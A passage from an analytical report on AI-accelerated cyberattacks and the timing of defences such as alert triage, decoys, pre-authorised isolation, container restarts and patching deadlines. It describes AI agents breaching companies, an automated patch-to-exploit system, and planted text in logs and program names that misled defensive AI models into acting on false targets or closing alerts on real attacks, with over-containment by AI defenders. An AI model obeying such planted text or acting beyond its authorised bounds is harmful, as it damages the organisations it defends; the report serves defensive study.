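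In a quarter of Palo Alto Networks' intrusion cases in 2025, attackers reached data theft within 72 minutes, so ten hours is not especially fast by comparison. However, the agents did much more in their ten hours than steal data. The company had also simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached theft in 25 minutes. The simulation indicates what may be feasible, but the September case is better evidence of what an attacker has done on a real network.

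The time recorded for the October 2026 entry into Anthropic's business systems depends on when the count starts. Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the figure that most people saw, 12 hours. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post story, adds that the agents found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the entry took days if counted from the first attempt.

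The 12 hours also end with the discovery of a way in, which is where CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto Networks' measurements begin. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long defenders had once the agents were inside. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. By then the researchers had already seen salary details and internal messages. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the entry's importance for national security and of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

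All three cases became public because someone thought them remarkable, and in two of them that person or company sells defences against such attacks. The cases show that AI agents can do much of the work of a serious intrusion within a day, but not how long such an intrusion usually takes, because nobody publishes the ones that stalled after a week.

### Whether AI explains the acceleration

CrowdStrike and Microsoft both attribute the increase in speed to AI. MalwareTech accepts that attackers are getting faster but disputes this explanation on three grounds.

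The first is timing. CrowdStrike's graph shows average breakout times falling steadily from 2021, but ChatGPT did not appear until 30 November 2022. Something else must have caused the early part of the fall, and MalwareTech sees little evidence that AI caused the later part. The graph does show that breakout times can fall without generative AI, but it is weak evidence of a trend that predates AI. It has only five yearly averages, and of the four changes between them, only the one from 2021 to 2022 came before ChatGPT had been available for any length of time.

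MalwareTech's second argument is that language models are slow. They produce roughly 30 to 400 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a model takes to answer a greeting. This is a fair objection if "machine speed" means the speed of a worm. It is weaker against the claim that AI speeds up targeted intrusions, because there the model replaces a human operator. If an intrusion needs 50 decisions, an operator who takes five minutes on each needs over four hours. A model that takes 30 seconds on each is slower than ordinary code but still finishes in 25 minutes.

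The third argument is that few attackers use AI for this part of the work. MalwareTech, who has spent over a decade studying criminal operations from the inside, says criminals take the easiest route, and that buying malware or access to a company's network from a specialist is usually cheaper than building something with AI. CrowdStrike did report an 89% increase in operations by attackers who use AI. But that figure counts operations, including uses such as inventing false identities for job applications, and doesn't show that attackers who used AI broke out sooner than those who didn't. MalwareTech looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times with and without AI and found none.

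Cases reported in the months around MalwareTech's article weaken the third argument as a description of late 2026. They include the intrusions at Hugging Face and at Unit 42's client, and a campaign named JadePuffer, identified in July 2026, which Microsoft cites as a sign that attackers are moving towards fully autonomous attacks. But these cases are too late to explain the statistics, because CrowdStrike's 29-minute average and Palo Alto Networks' 72-minute limit for the fastest quarter both describe 2025. The one well-documented campaign by AI agents from that year, which Anthropic disclosed, was espionage, so it would not count towards CrowdStrike's average for crime.

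AI could still have contributed less visibly, for example by writing scripts that a human operator then ran. Palo Alto Networks found such scripts in a ransomware case, where they sped up deployment across hundreds of systems. It also concedes that much of attackers' use of AI happens on their own machines, where investigators cannot observe it directly. Its report contains another explanation that does not involve AI. Weaknesses in how companies manage accounts and access played a material part in nearly 90% of its cases, and an intruder who logs in with valid credentials meets fewer obstacles and moves faster.

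On this evidence, MalwareTech is probably right that AI agents had little to do with the speeds recorded in 2025. But if criminals reached an average breakout time of 29 minutes while still making most of their decisions by hand, automating those decisions could make attacks even faster. MalwareTech gives a similar warning about defensive products that rely on AI, saying "all bets are going to be off" if attackers adopt capable AI tools at scale.

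### Choosing a figure for the test

The cause matters for predicting how fast attacks will be in a few years, but it doesn't affect whether a racing control works today.

What does matter today is which published time the control has to beat. Take a team that needs 60 minutes from the intruder's entry to containment:

| Published time | What the intruder has done by then | Result for the 60-minute team |
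|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds (fastest breakout) | Reached a second machine | More than 59 minutes late |
| 4 minutes (one intrusion) | Begun to copy data out | 56 minutes late |
| 29 minutes (average breakout) | Reached a second machine | 31 minutes late |
| 72 minutes (fastest quarter, upper limit) | Stolen data | 12 minutes to spare at the limit |
| Under 10 hours (Unit 42's case) | Taken over much of a company's network | Up to 9 hours to spare |
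| 2 days (median) | Stolen data | 47 hours to spare |

Whether the team passes depends on which row it is compared with. A control meant to confine an intruder to one machine should be compared with the breakout times, and on average this team is too slow for that. Times to theft are the right comparison for a control meant to prevent data theft, and the team would have been too late for about 22% of the intrusions in Palo Alto Networks' 2025 figures, up from 19% a year earlier. This percentage is more useful than a comparison with the median time to theft, which the team beats by almost two days.

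Moore and colleagues similarly warned that a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly. In their simulations, a worm like Code Red infected 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours on average, but a defender who wanted 95% certainty had to plan for 80%. Taking the same precaution against a 27-second breakout time rules out any control that requires someone to read an alert first.

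Even the 22% holds only if the team's hour starts when the intruder gets in. Published times are measured from entry, which investigators often work out only afterwards, while a team's own records usually start at the alert. If the alert comes 40 minutes after entry, a team that takes an hour to respond finishes 100 minutes after entry, the starting point Palo Alto Networks uses, and is too late to stop more than a quarter of the thefts.

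## Alert and response: where the minutes go

Most organisations rely more on the SOC's response to alerts than on any other racing control. In the earlier example, the defender's 120 minutes cover five stages of this work. Software records what machines and accounts do and raises an alert when something matches a rule. An analyst then triages the alert, checking whether it is false and how urgent it is. If it looks real, the analyst escalates it to someone with more authority. That person decides what to shut off, usually after talking to whoever runs the affected systems, and then someone has to carry out the decision.

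The first column of figures below divides the 120 minutes among these stages. The other two show the effect of changing part of the process.

| Stage | As it stands (min) | Automated triage (min) | Isolation authorised in advance (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Triage | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Escalation | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Decision | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Containment | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 101 | 18 |
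| Break-even compression | 4 | 4.8 | 27 |

Cutting triage from 20 minutes to one still leaves a total of 101 minutes, more than twice the length of the 48-minute attack. In the last column, someone with authority has agreed beforehand that certain alerts justify disconnecting a machine from the network, so nobody has to escalate or decide anything during the attack. Software isolates the machine in two minutes, and the defender finishes in 18 minutes, with 30 to spare. Detection takes up 15 of those 18 minutes, so almost all further improvement has to come from faster detection.

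### The delay after triage

The split is illustrative, but there are measurements for some stages. In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a system that traces the origin of attacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, built an AI agent that investigates suspicious activity in cloud storage and delivers a report four to five minutes after the first event. The agent spent about 25 seconds waiting for the cloud provider's logs, 35 seconds looking up accounts and permissions, and a minute writing the report. The longest part was a deliberate three-minute wait to see which other events belonged to the same session. A shorter wait would make a slow attack more likely to look like several unrelated ones. Even with the three-minute wait, this happened in one of the ten trials, when the simulated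 intruder paused for 20 minutes.

Evidence on the later stages comes mostly from practitioners' experience. MalwareTech argues that the time SOCs spend on alerts is a small part of the problem. Getting from an alert to completed remediation, which means removing the intruder and closing the ways back in, can take days. Ransomware often strikes after the SOC has declared a critical incident but before anyone has begun to act on it. If remediation takes 30 minutes, a human intruder who needs the average 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine will do so before remediation is complete, even if triage takes a millisecond.

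Stolen credentials are a common cause of the delay. Locking them immediately would shut the intruder out, but it would also stop any service that uses them, so organisations hesitate. MalwareTech gives no figures for how often any of this happens, but the argument holds without them as long as the arithmetic in the table is roughly right. Faster triage alone could beat the 48-minute attack only if triage takes up most of the 120 minutes.

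### What a queue does to response time

MalwareTech also blames organisations that switch on every alert their products offer, because the resulting backlog gives an intruder more time. A simple queue shows how quickly that time grows. Suppose alerts arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and a team works through them one after another at an average rate of μ an hour. With the usual assumption that handling times are exponential, the mean time from an alert's arrival to its completion is

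1 / (μ − λ) hours

If the team can clear 12 alerts an hour and 10 arrive, an alert takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to resolution, and 25 of those minutes are spent waiting. The average rises to 60 minutes if 11 arrive an hour, and to two hours if 11.5 do. At 12, the backlog grows without limit.

An attacker who sets off one extra false alarm an hour therefore adds 30 minutes to the average response. In the running example, this would lengthen detection and response from 120 minutes to 150 and lower the break-even compression from 4 to 3.2. Software that makes many attempts at once can both shorten the attack and lengthen the response. It may lengthen the response even if nobody planned that, because its failed attempts can set off alarms.

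Running close to capacity is normal. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), which tests an alert-inspection centre against a simulated adversary, describes managers who keep the arrival rate just below the rate their analysts can handle, since a wider margin would leave analysts idle. In normal operation an alert there waited about an hour for analysis, with 1,175 in the queue at any time. Analysts spend 80% of their effort on alerts, and in an emergency they can add the other 20%, along with some of their managers' time and colleagues on call. In the small queue above, the analysts' extra effort alone would raise capacity from 12 alerts an hour to 15 and cut the average time at 11 arrivals an hour from 60 minutes to 15. But people can't keep up that effort for long, and an attacker that doesn't tire can wait until they stop.

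A sudden surge of alerts is worse than a steady rise. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) attributes the most serious failures in alert handling to surges rather than to ordinary volumes. If 100 alerts reach the team at once and it handles 12 an hour, the next alert waits 500 minutes, which is longer than the 480 minutes the attack takes at human speed. With ten more alerts arriving every hour, the team needs about 50 hours to clear the backlog.

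A hundred alerts is a plausible number. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at about 100 a day and the largest at close to 1,000, although it notes that reported volumes vary enormously and that no standard benchmark exists. Teams handle the most severe alerts first, so a flood of trivial ones delays the important ones less than the formula suggests. To delay those further, an attacker has to produce false alarms that look severe. *RADAMS* (2021) models this tactic as an "informational denial-of-service" attack, in which feints use up the attention of the analysts who first inspect alerts.

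The best argument for automated triage is that removing false alerts can greatly shorten the time the remaining alerts take. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the logs of a large cloud company and gave the alerts to a language model, which removed about 90% of the false ones. If nearly all of the 11 alerts an hour are false, a similar filter would leave the team with about one an hour, and the average time would fall from 60 minutes to under six.

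However, the model also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks it saw. Nobody responds to these attacks, so they don't count towards the average response time, and an organisation that judges the filter by speed alone will miss the problem. Canale reduced the loss by adding a fixed rule that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts before the model could assess them. About 80% of the detected attacks then reached a person regardless of what the model concluded. Of the attacks still left to the model, it wrongly dismissed none of the 25 in the first three simulated worlds and four in three new ones.

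### Decoys that start the clock earlier

If the first two steps of the 48-minute attack leave no trace, the defender's response starts only at minute 15. The 18-minute response then contains the intruder at minute 33, three minutes before the intruder starts copying data.

A decoy creates an earlier chance to detect an intruder. It may be a fake server, file or password that no employee has a reason to touch. Suppose the intruder tries a fake administrator's password at minute 10. If the alert takes one minute, triage takes one and isolation takes two, the intruder is contained at minute 14, before moving to a second machine. The alert also needs less checking than most, which makes it a good candidate for an automatic response.

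*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether AI agents fall for decoys. The target was a mock web service with synthetic records, and the attackers were small language models running on a local computer. In a first run, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a page that leaked a real access key. The model read the key and took the records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service in 20 sessions each. The agent stole the records in every session with the real leak in place and in none with the leak closed. It also stole nothing when a fake key replaced the real one, but in 19 of those 20 sessions it used the fake key and the service cut it off. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the theft, so the decoy's benefit was a fast and reliable alarm. In a separate test on Google Cloud, an attacker logged in to a decoy service and had its next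 request refused within 303 milliseconds, though that is a single observation.

Runs with several agents gave two less encouraging results. Three agents lost access 39 to 59 seconds after they received the fake key, but the others kept theirs. Cutting off one copy of an attacker does not contain the attack if the rest can continue. In another run, a legitimate AI agent that had been given the correct key used the fake one instead and lost its access too. Contact with a decoy is weaker evidence of an intruder in a company whose own software agents explore its systems.

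Attackers can also learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that recognised open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and in 19% when they did not. An agent that recognises a decoy may still be caught by it, because according to research cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. An organisation should still assume that some intruders will avoid every decoy, leaving only its ordinary detection to catch them.

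### Deciding before the attack

Authorising isolation in advance removes 55 minutes of escalation and decision from the response, because people make the decision beforehand on an ordinary working day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) calls this a pre-authorised action envelope. An accountable person defines which actions software may take on its own and within what bounds, and every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Software takes these actions at once, and people check a sample afterwards. Software may not take any action outside the envelope without approval, even if the action is urgent.

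Ghanem uses five criteria to decide how freely software may take an action: the harm if the action is wrong, how easily someone can undo it, whether the time available is shorter than a competent person needs, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the information behind it. Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight because an error that can be undone causes only a temporary loss. Software may block a network address on its own if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine if the organisation has a tested, automatic way to restore it; otherwise, a person must approve each case. Only people may change the envelope of actions that software may take on its own.

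Compression alters only the time criterion. As attacks speed up, there are more decisions that a person can't review in time, and for those Ghanem allows only bounded automation or no automated action. An organisation that sorted its actions when attacks took eight hours may need to sort them again.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts a more detailed scheme from self-driving cars, whose makers must state the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. It sets limits for security software based on the kind of system, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the action. In the paper's example, the software may isolate test machines during normal supervised operation. It needs two people's approval to act on production access roles, and it may not revoke every credential in the organisation. During maintenance or a migration, automatic containment switches off and the software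 only advises.

Kang and colleagues describe two hypothetical failures. In the first, an approved migration renames files in bulk on an important server, and software classifies this as ransomware and isolates the server. The isolation is reversible and well logged, and a person can override it, but the software has no information about the migration. In the second, a clock drifts during maintenance, so the one-time codes that employees type at login stop matching. The software classifies the burst of failed logins as an attack on passwords and locks every account. They would require two independent signs of ransomware before isolating a server, and would never let software lock accounts across the whole organisation.

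Switching to advice during maintenance protects the business from the first failure, but it also makes the response slow again. An intruder who knows when the next migration is due has a reason to attack then.

Kang and colleagues also propose measuring human oversight as the probability that a qualified person could override the software within a set time. An organisation can estimate this from records of how quickly people acknowledge alerts. The measure is useful because an override is itself a racing control, in which a person has to stop the defensive software before its mistake does damage. Rehearsed rollback makes that race less important. Neither paper tests its scheme in a working SOC, so they are better evidence of what an organisation needs to decide than of how well those decisions work.

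### Healthy machines isolated for each real attack

The share of automatic isolations that are mistakes depends heavily on how rare attacks are. For example, an organisation might have 10,000 machines and a real intrusion on one of them every 100 days, or one attack per million machine-days. Suppose its detection rule catches 80% of intrusions and wrongly isolates one healthy machine in 10,000 each day. On average, the rule isolates 100 healthy machines for each real attack, or 125 for each attack it catches. More than 99% of its isolations are therefore mistakes, despite the low false alarm rate.

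Stefan Axelsson described this effect in intrusion detection in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. The same effect makes published error rates hard to apply to other companies. In one of Canale's simulations, software that automatically acted to contain threats took 16 actions a day, and only two of them hit something harmless. But the simulated company faced 73 attacks in a day and a half. At a company with one attack every 100 days, two wrong actions a day would add up to 200 for each attack.

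Whether 100 wrongful isolations are too many depends on how much working time each one takes away. If each stops one employee from working for half an hour, the total is 50 hours. Ransomware that stopped all 10,000 machines for an eight-hour day would take away 80,000 hours. Even if only one intrusion in a hundred would have ended that way, a rule that catches 80% of intrusions saves an average of 640 hours per intrusion, compared with the 50 lost to wrongful isolations. MalwareTech makes the same case without the numbers, arguing that "You can always reconnect an endpoint" but can't undo a ransomware attack on a network. MalwareTech therefore recommends immediate isolation and credential lockout for alerts that rarely misfire, such as those for copying passwords from memory. Most products that monitor individual machines already offer this without AI.

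The calculation changes for machines that the whole business depends on. If 50 of the 10,000 are such servers, the rule wrongly isolates one of them every 200 days on average, and probably more often, because administrators do unusual things on servers. Requiring two signs of an attack helps only if the signs are independent, and a bulk migration might well produce both.

### Restarting a machine instead of isolating it

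False alarms matter less when the response is less disruptive. The Dutch research organisation TNO has software that responds to a suspected attack by restarting the affected application from a clean copy, which takes about ten seconds. A hundred needless restarts would take under 17 minutes in total, and users might not notice them if several copies of the application were running.

The software builds on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications in containers, which are packaged copies that can start quickly from a stored image. Kubernetes regularly sends each container a signal and restarts any that does not respond. TNO places a small program beside each container to intercept this signal. If the program has detected a break-in followed by malicious code running, it does not respond, and Kubernetes restarts the container. The restart wipes anything the attacker left in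 memory or temporary files, even if nobody knew it was there.

In *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested self-healing software on a deliberately vulnerable web application. They ran two kinds of attack ten times each, with two rounds of attack and recovery per run. Both began by guessing a password, then one injected database commands and the other ran commands on the server. Every attack succeeded at first, but the software detected each one and wiped its effects with a restart. Detection took an average of 3.2 seconds for the database attack and 3.8 for the server attack, and the restart took 9.1 and 9.6 seconds. The whole response took about 13 seconds, with no person involved.

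The software still has to act faster than the attacker, but in seconds rather than minutes. Gijsen and colleagues used a mathematical model to calculate how often the software would have to check four copies of the application to keep an average of three running and clean. If an attacker needs ten minutes to break into a copy and 15 seconds to spread to the next, a check every 18 seconds is enough. If the attacker can break in within a minute, the software has to check every three seconds, which is about as long as detection takes. The four-copy arrangement was modelled but not tested, and the model assumes exponentially distributed times. The experiment used attack scripts written by people, so it doesn't show how the software would cope with an AI agent that changes its methods.

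The experiment also showed two ways a fast, persistent attacker could win. To avoid overreacting, the software ignores repeats of the same attack technique for 60 seconds, so an attacker who returns right after a restart can get in unnoticed. Kubernetes also delays further restarts when a container has restarted too often, and in the experiment, the delays began after five restarts. Shortening the 60-second window or raising the restart limit would help against attackers but make needless restarts more likely, and Gijsen and colleagues doubt that any one setting suits every case.

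Restarting also leaves in place the flaw that let the attacker in. Gijsen and colleagues note that a persistent attacker would keep attacking, and their software would keep responding, until something else fixed the application. Restarts are useful mainly because they keep a service running while people find and fix the flaw at their own pace.

### The dispute over who decides

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) recommends that an AI model investigate every alert before a human sees it. During an incident, the model should take notes, gather evidence and follow several lines of inquiry at once, while humans decide on containment and on what to tell customers and the public. The guidance also recommends that organisations settle in advance who can authorise emergency steps, such as taking a service offline, and how fast.

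A post sponsored by the training company QA on the website of ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, takes the opposite view. It argues that almost every organisation that wants autonomous defence keeps it in observation mode, because whoever lets it act will answer for any outage it causes. The software then finds a threat at machine speed but waits for a human, and "that gap is now part of the attack surface". The post proposes defining when software may act, under what conditions and with what safeguards. QA has a commercial interest in the subject and offers no data, but the post's account of liability explains why organisations might accept a slow response they know to be dangerous.

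MalwareTech's position fits neither side. MalwareTech considers automatic containment essential but argues that fixed rules should trigger it, and calls relying on AI agents in place of analysts "a band-aid on top of an existing band-aid". A defending model has the harder job because it must locate the intruder and determine what they have taken while keeping the business running, whereas an attacking model mostly has to check whether its last step worked.

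Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "human oversight". Ghanem points out that it can mean that a person approves each action or that a person sets limits and supervises. Anthropic's advice to decide beforehand who may act, and how fast, is already a step towards the second meaning. In the running example, suppose a person with full authority is awake, has the evidence and takes five minutes to decide. The response then takes 23 minutes instead of 18. Either response is fast enough to stop the 48-minute attack and too slow to stop an intruder who starts copying data after four minutes, since detection alone takes 15. The extra five minutes change the outcome only for attacks that take between 18 and 23 minutes.

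If nobody is awake, the five-minute wait for a person may become an hour or a weekend, as at Hugging Face. The wait also matters more when detection is quick. With a decoy that raises an alert in one minute, an automatic response takes four minutes and a human response takes nine. The case for automatic action is therefore strongest at night and for the alerts an organisation trusts most.

Experiments with AI models in charge of containment support caution about giving them broad permission to act. Canale compared two policies on the 73 simulated attacks. When a human reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model acted on its own confident verdicts, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and humans had to handle only six alerts a day instead of 76, but the defence contained only 17 attacks. Canale describes the human reviewers only by how long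 they take, so the simulation may overstate their performance by leaving out the mistakes that tired people make.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) found the opposite fault, too much containment. Four leading models each investigated 40 simulated incidents and could isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while an attacker advanced through a fixed series of stages. All four identified the real threat whenever they acted, but in 45% to 82.5% of incidents they also took at least one action against something harmless. GPT-5.2, the fastest, first acted at about the fourth of 15 steps and made this mistake in 82.5% of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made it in 45%, but it contained nothing in more than a third of incidents.

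Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are probably out of date. The trade-off between acting early and acting correctly is likely to last longer, because a model that acts at step four has less evidence than one that acts at step eleven. Defenders can avoid much of this problem by setting a fixed rule for a narrow kind of alert, because they then make the judgement beforehand.

### Provoking the defence

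Any automatic response gives an attacker a way to cause an outage. For example, the login lock from the beginning of the report closes an account after ten wrong passwords. Even while the lock limits guessing as intended, an attacker can use it to keep employees out of 10,000 accounts by making about 111 wrong guesses a second, which one program can easily do.

Attackers can provoke software that interprets evidence more subtly, by planting text for it to read. Barnes planted instructions and false leads in the emails and logs that the models read. Crude orders rarely worked, but in 15% to 25% of incidents, text that fitted the context led a model to act on a target that appeared only in the planted material. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that intruders write part of any cloud log, because the provider records the names they give to files and programs. A decoy makes this manipulation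 easier, since the intruder can assume that a defender will read the record of whatever happens there. Manivannan and Alharthi's prototype does not yet guard against such manipulation.

Planted text can also make the defence close alerts on real attacks. In Canale's tests, the attacker could see only whether an alert stayed open. Within eight tries, it got the weaker of two models to close the alerts for 56% of the attacks that the model had at first kept open. The strings that worked were cover stories, such as a claim in a program's name that the operations team had authorised a debugging session.

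To guard against forged alerts, Ghifiardi's service accepted alerts only from the decoy's verified address, required a cryptographic signature and rejected any message more than 30 seconds old. A forged alert and a replayed one both failed. The service cut off only the client that had touched the decoy, for 15 minutes, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. These checks stop an intruder from inventing an alert about someone else. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can still use it to touch the decoy, and the service would then cut off the employee, which is the right response because the account is compromised.

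A limit on the number of automatic actions protects against a mass lockout like the one Kang and colleagues imagine, which they attribute partly to the lack of such a limit. If software may isolate at most 20 machines an hour, an intruder can't provoke it into taking down a company with 10,000. But the intruder can use up the allowance by setting off alerts on 20 unimportant machines before moving to the one that matters, much as five quick attacks were enough to slow the restarts in TNO's experiment. Reserving part of the allowance for the most important systems makes this harder. Once the allowance runs out, a person has to decide on every further machine, and the response takes as long as it did before automation.

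## Patching, expiry and review: controls that run on a clock

Some controls act on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. A company may install software fixes once a month, let access tokens expire after an hour and check every quarter who has access to which systems. Each interval is safe only if attackers usually need longer than that to do harm. If attackers get faster, the control can fail even when nobody has missed an alert or responded too slowly.

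### From published fix to installed fix

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and most of the time before installation is spent waiting. An organisation first has to learn that it runs the affected software, usually from a scanner whose maker writes a detection rule for each new flaw. Pathak (2026) notes in *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* that one common scanner fetches new rules daily, while the maker of another takes days to release them. The scan then has to run, someone has to approve the change, and installation may have to wait for a night when the machine can restart.

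If a flaw becomes public at a random moment, the average wait for each step is half its interval. These intervals are illustrative:

| Step | Happens every | Average wait (days) | Longest wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner rules arrive | Day | 0.5 | 1 |
| The scan runs | Week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Managers approve changes | Two weeks | 7 | 14 |
| Machines may restart | 30 days | 15 | 30 |
| Total | | 26 | 52 |

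Nobody works on the patch during these 26 days, so working harder would not shorten them much. Pathak proposes software that derives its own rules from public catalogues of flaws and applies them within a fraction of a second, but this would save at most four days. Dropping the waits for approval and restarts would save 22, which is why Anthropic calls a two-week approval cycle for patches a security risk in itself.

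Real delays are similar in length. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures on flaws that attackers were already using. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Anyone can compare a program's code before and after a patch. If the new version rejects file names that contain a certain character, the old version presumably accepted them, and an attacker now knows what to send to a machine that hasn't been updated. Attackers can therefore start working on an exploit as soon as the patch is published, which is also when defenders can start installing it. Anthropic describes the attackers' work as "mechanical analysis" at which AI models excel.

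In November 2026 Google reported that attackers had automated this work from start to finish with a system it named exploit_agent, which was found on a server where they kept their tools (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). The system uses several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026). When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it without human approval. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

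*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe no earlier attack ran from end to end without a human. The Hugging Face intrusion came first, but it began with models under test, whereas here someone built a system to carry out attacks. The server also held password-guessing scripts, so the stolen data doesn't show how many victims were compromised through an exploit made from a patch.

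Neither Otto nor Riley gives a measured time from patch to working exploit for exploit_agent, so its speed can't be compared with a patch cycle. The finding does show that the work can run unattended. The nearest figure in Otto's account concerns two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the fixes on 21 October, but most did not work.

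Two other cases give better timings. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software when the flaws became public in late August 2026. Riley reports that security researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruder gained administrator rights over the whole Windows network within minutes. Several groups linked to China began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025, according to The CyberWire.

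### Averages below zero

Microsoft's 2026 figure leaves unclear how long defenders have to patch. Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, reports a median of under 24 hours from a flaw's discovery to its "weaponization", but elsewhere in the article describes the end point as active exploitation. These are different events, because a finished exploit may sit unused. The interval also starts at discovery, which can come before a patch exists. If a researcher finds a flaw and writes an exploit the same afternoon, and the vendor publishes a fix a month later, the time to weaponisation is a few hours, but defenders have no less time to patch.

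Mandiant's time-to-exploit is closer to what a patching team needs, because it measures the time from a patch's publication to the first observed attack. xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) puts the average at 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023 and −1 in 2024, with an estimate of −7 for 2025. An organisation that took 43 days to patch would have finished 20 days before the average first attack in 2018–19, but 38 days after it in 2023.

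A negative average means that attackers often struck before a patch existed, but patching can still prevent attacks. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is −7 days, yet a company that patches within two weeks fixes the second flaw in time. The measure also covers only exploited flaws and records the first attack anywhere, which for most organisations comes well before an attack on them. Automated campaigns shorten that gap. ITPro quotes a Google analyst on criminals who used AI agents to complete a mass exploitation campaign in six hours.

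No patching schedule helps against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before its vendor knows of it. Otto reports that Google counted 22 of these in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and a monthly average of eight in 2025. But known flaws still matter a great deal. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that intruders got in through flaws in third-party software 44.5% of the time in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half, and that they mostly used flaws that were already public. The figures cover only part of what Google observed, so the size of the increase may differ elsewhere.

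### The deadlines

According to the software company Automox, US federal agencies used to have 15 days to fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and about two weeks to fix any flaw on the government's list of those under attack. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced both rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, partly because AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes (CISA, 2026).

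The directive uses four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit, whether the exploit gives control of the system, and whether attackers are already using it. If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies must fix it within three days. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days and the next scheduled upgrade. The new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, applies matching rules to its providers from the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Most of its older certified services scan monthly, which FedRAMP calls "insufficient". It also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the provider has evidence otherwise.

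Patching within three days would have beaten the PaperCut campaign by one day but been too late for the first attacks on React2Shell. The directive allows for such attacks by requiring agencies to check whether someone has already broken in, as well as to patch within three days, since patching doesn't remove an intruder who got in on the first day. The strictest deadline applies only once attackers have started exploiting a flaw.

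Anthropic's advice is stricter for internet-facing systems: patch within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and within days for other flaws. The 24-hour deadline works only if defenders know that an exploit exists. They can find out when a researcher publishes one, but a system like exploit_agent doesn't publish its exploits, so the defender's 24 hours may start long after the attacks do. For exposed systems, it is safer to count from the publication of the patch.

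### Which patches to hurry

Attackers exploit only a minority of published flaws, as Pathak points out. That is a good reason not to treat every patch as an emergency, but if the share stays constant, the number of exploited flaws grows as more are published. If attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws, for instance, they would use 700 in a year with 50,000 new flaws and 1,400 in a year with 100,000. A low share also doesn't justify waiting to see which flaws attackers choose, because they tend to build exploits for those soon after disclosure.

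A patch rushed out without testing may break the system it was meant to protect, so Anthropic recommends automatic installation only where the organisation can accept the risk of an outage. Suppose a company installs 1,000 patches a year and one in 200 causes an outage if rushed. Rushing them all would cause five outages a year, while rushing only the most urgent 1% would cause one every twenty years. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

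The saving depends on picking the right 1%. Anthropic suggests starting with the flaws on CISA's list and then using a public scoring system, updated daily, that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

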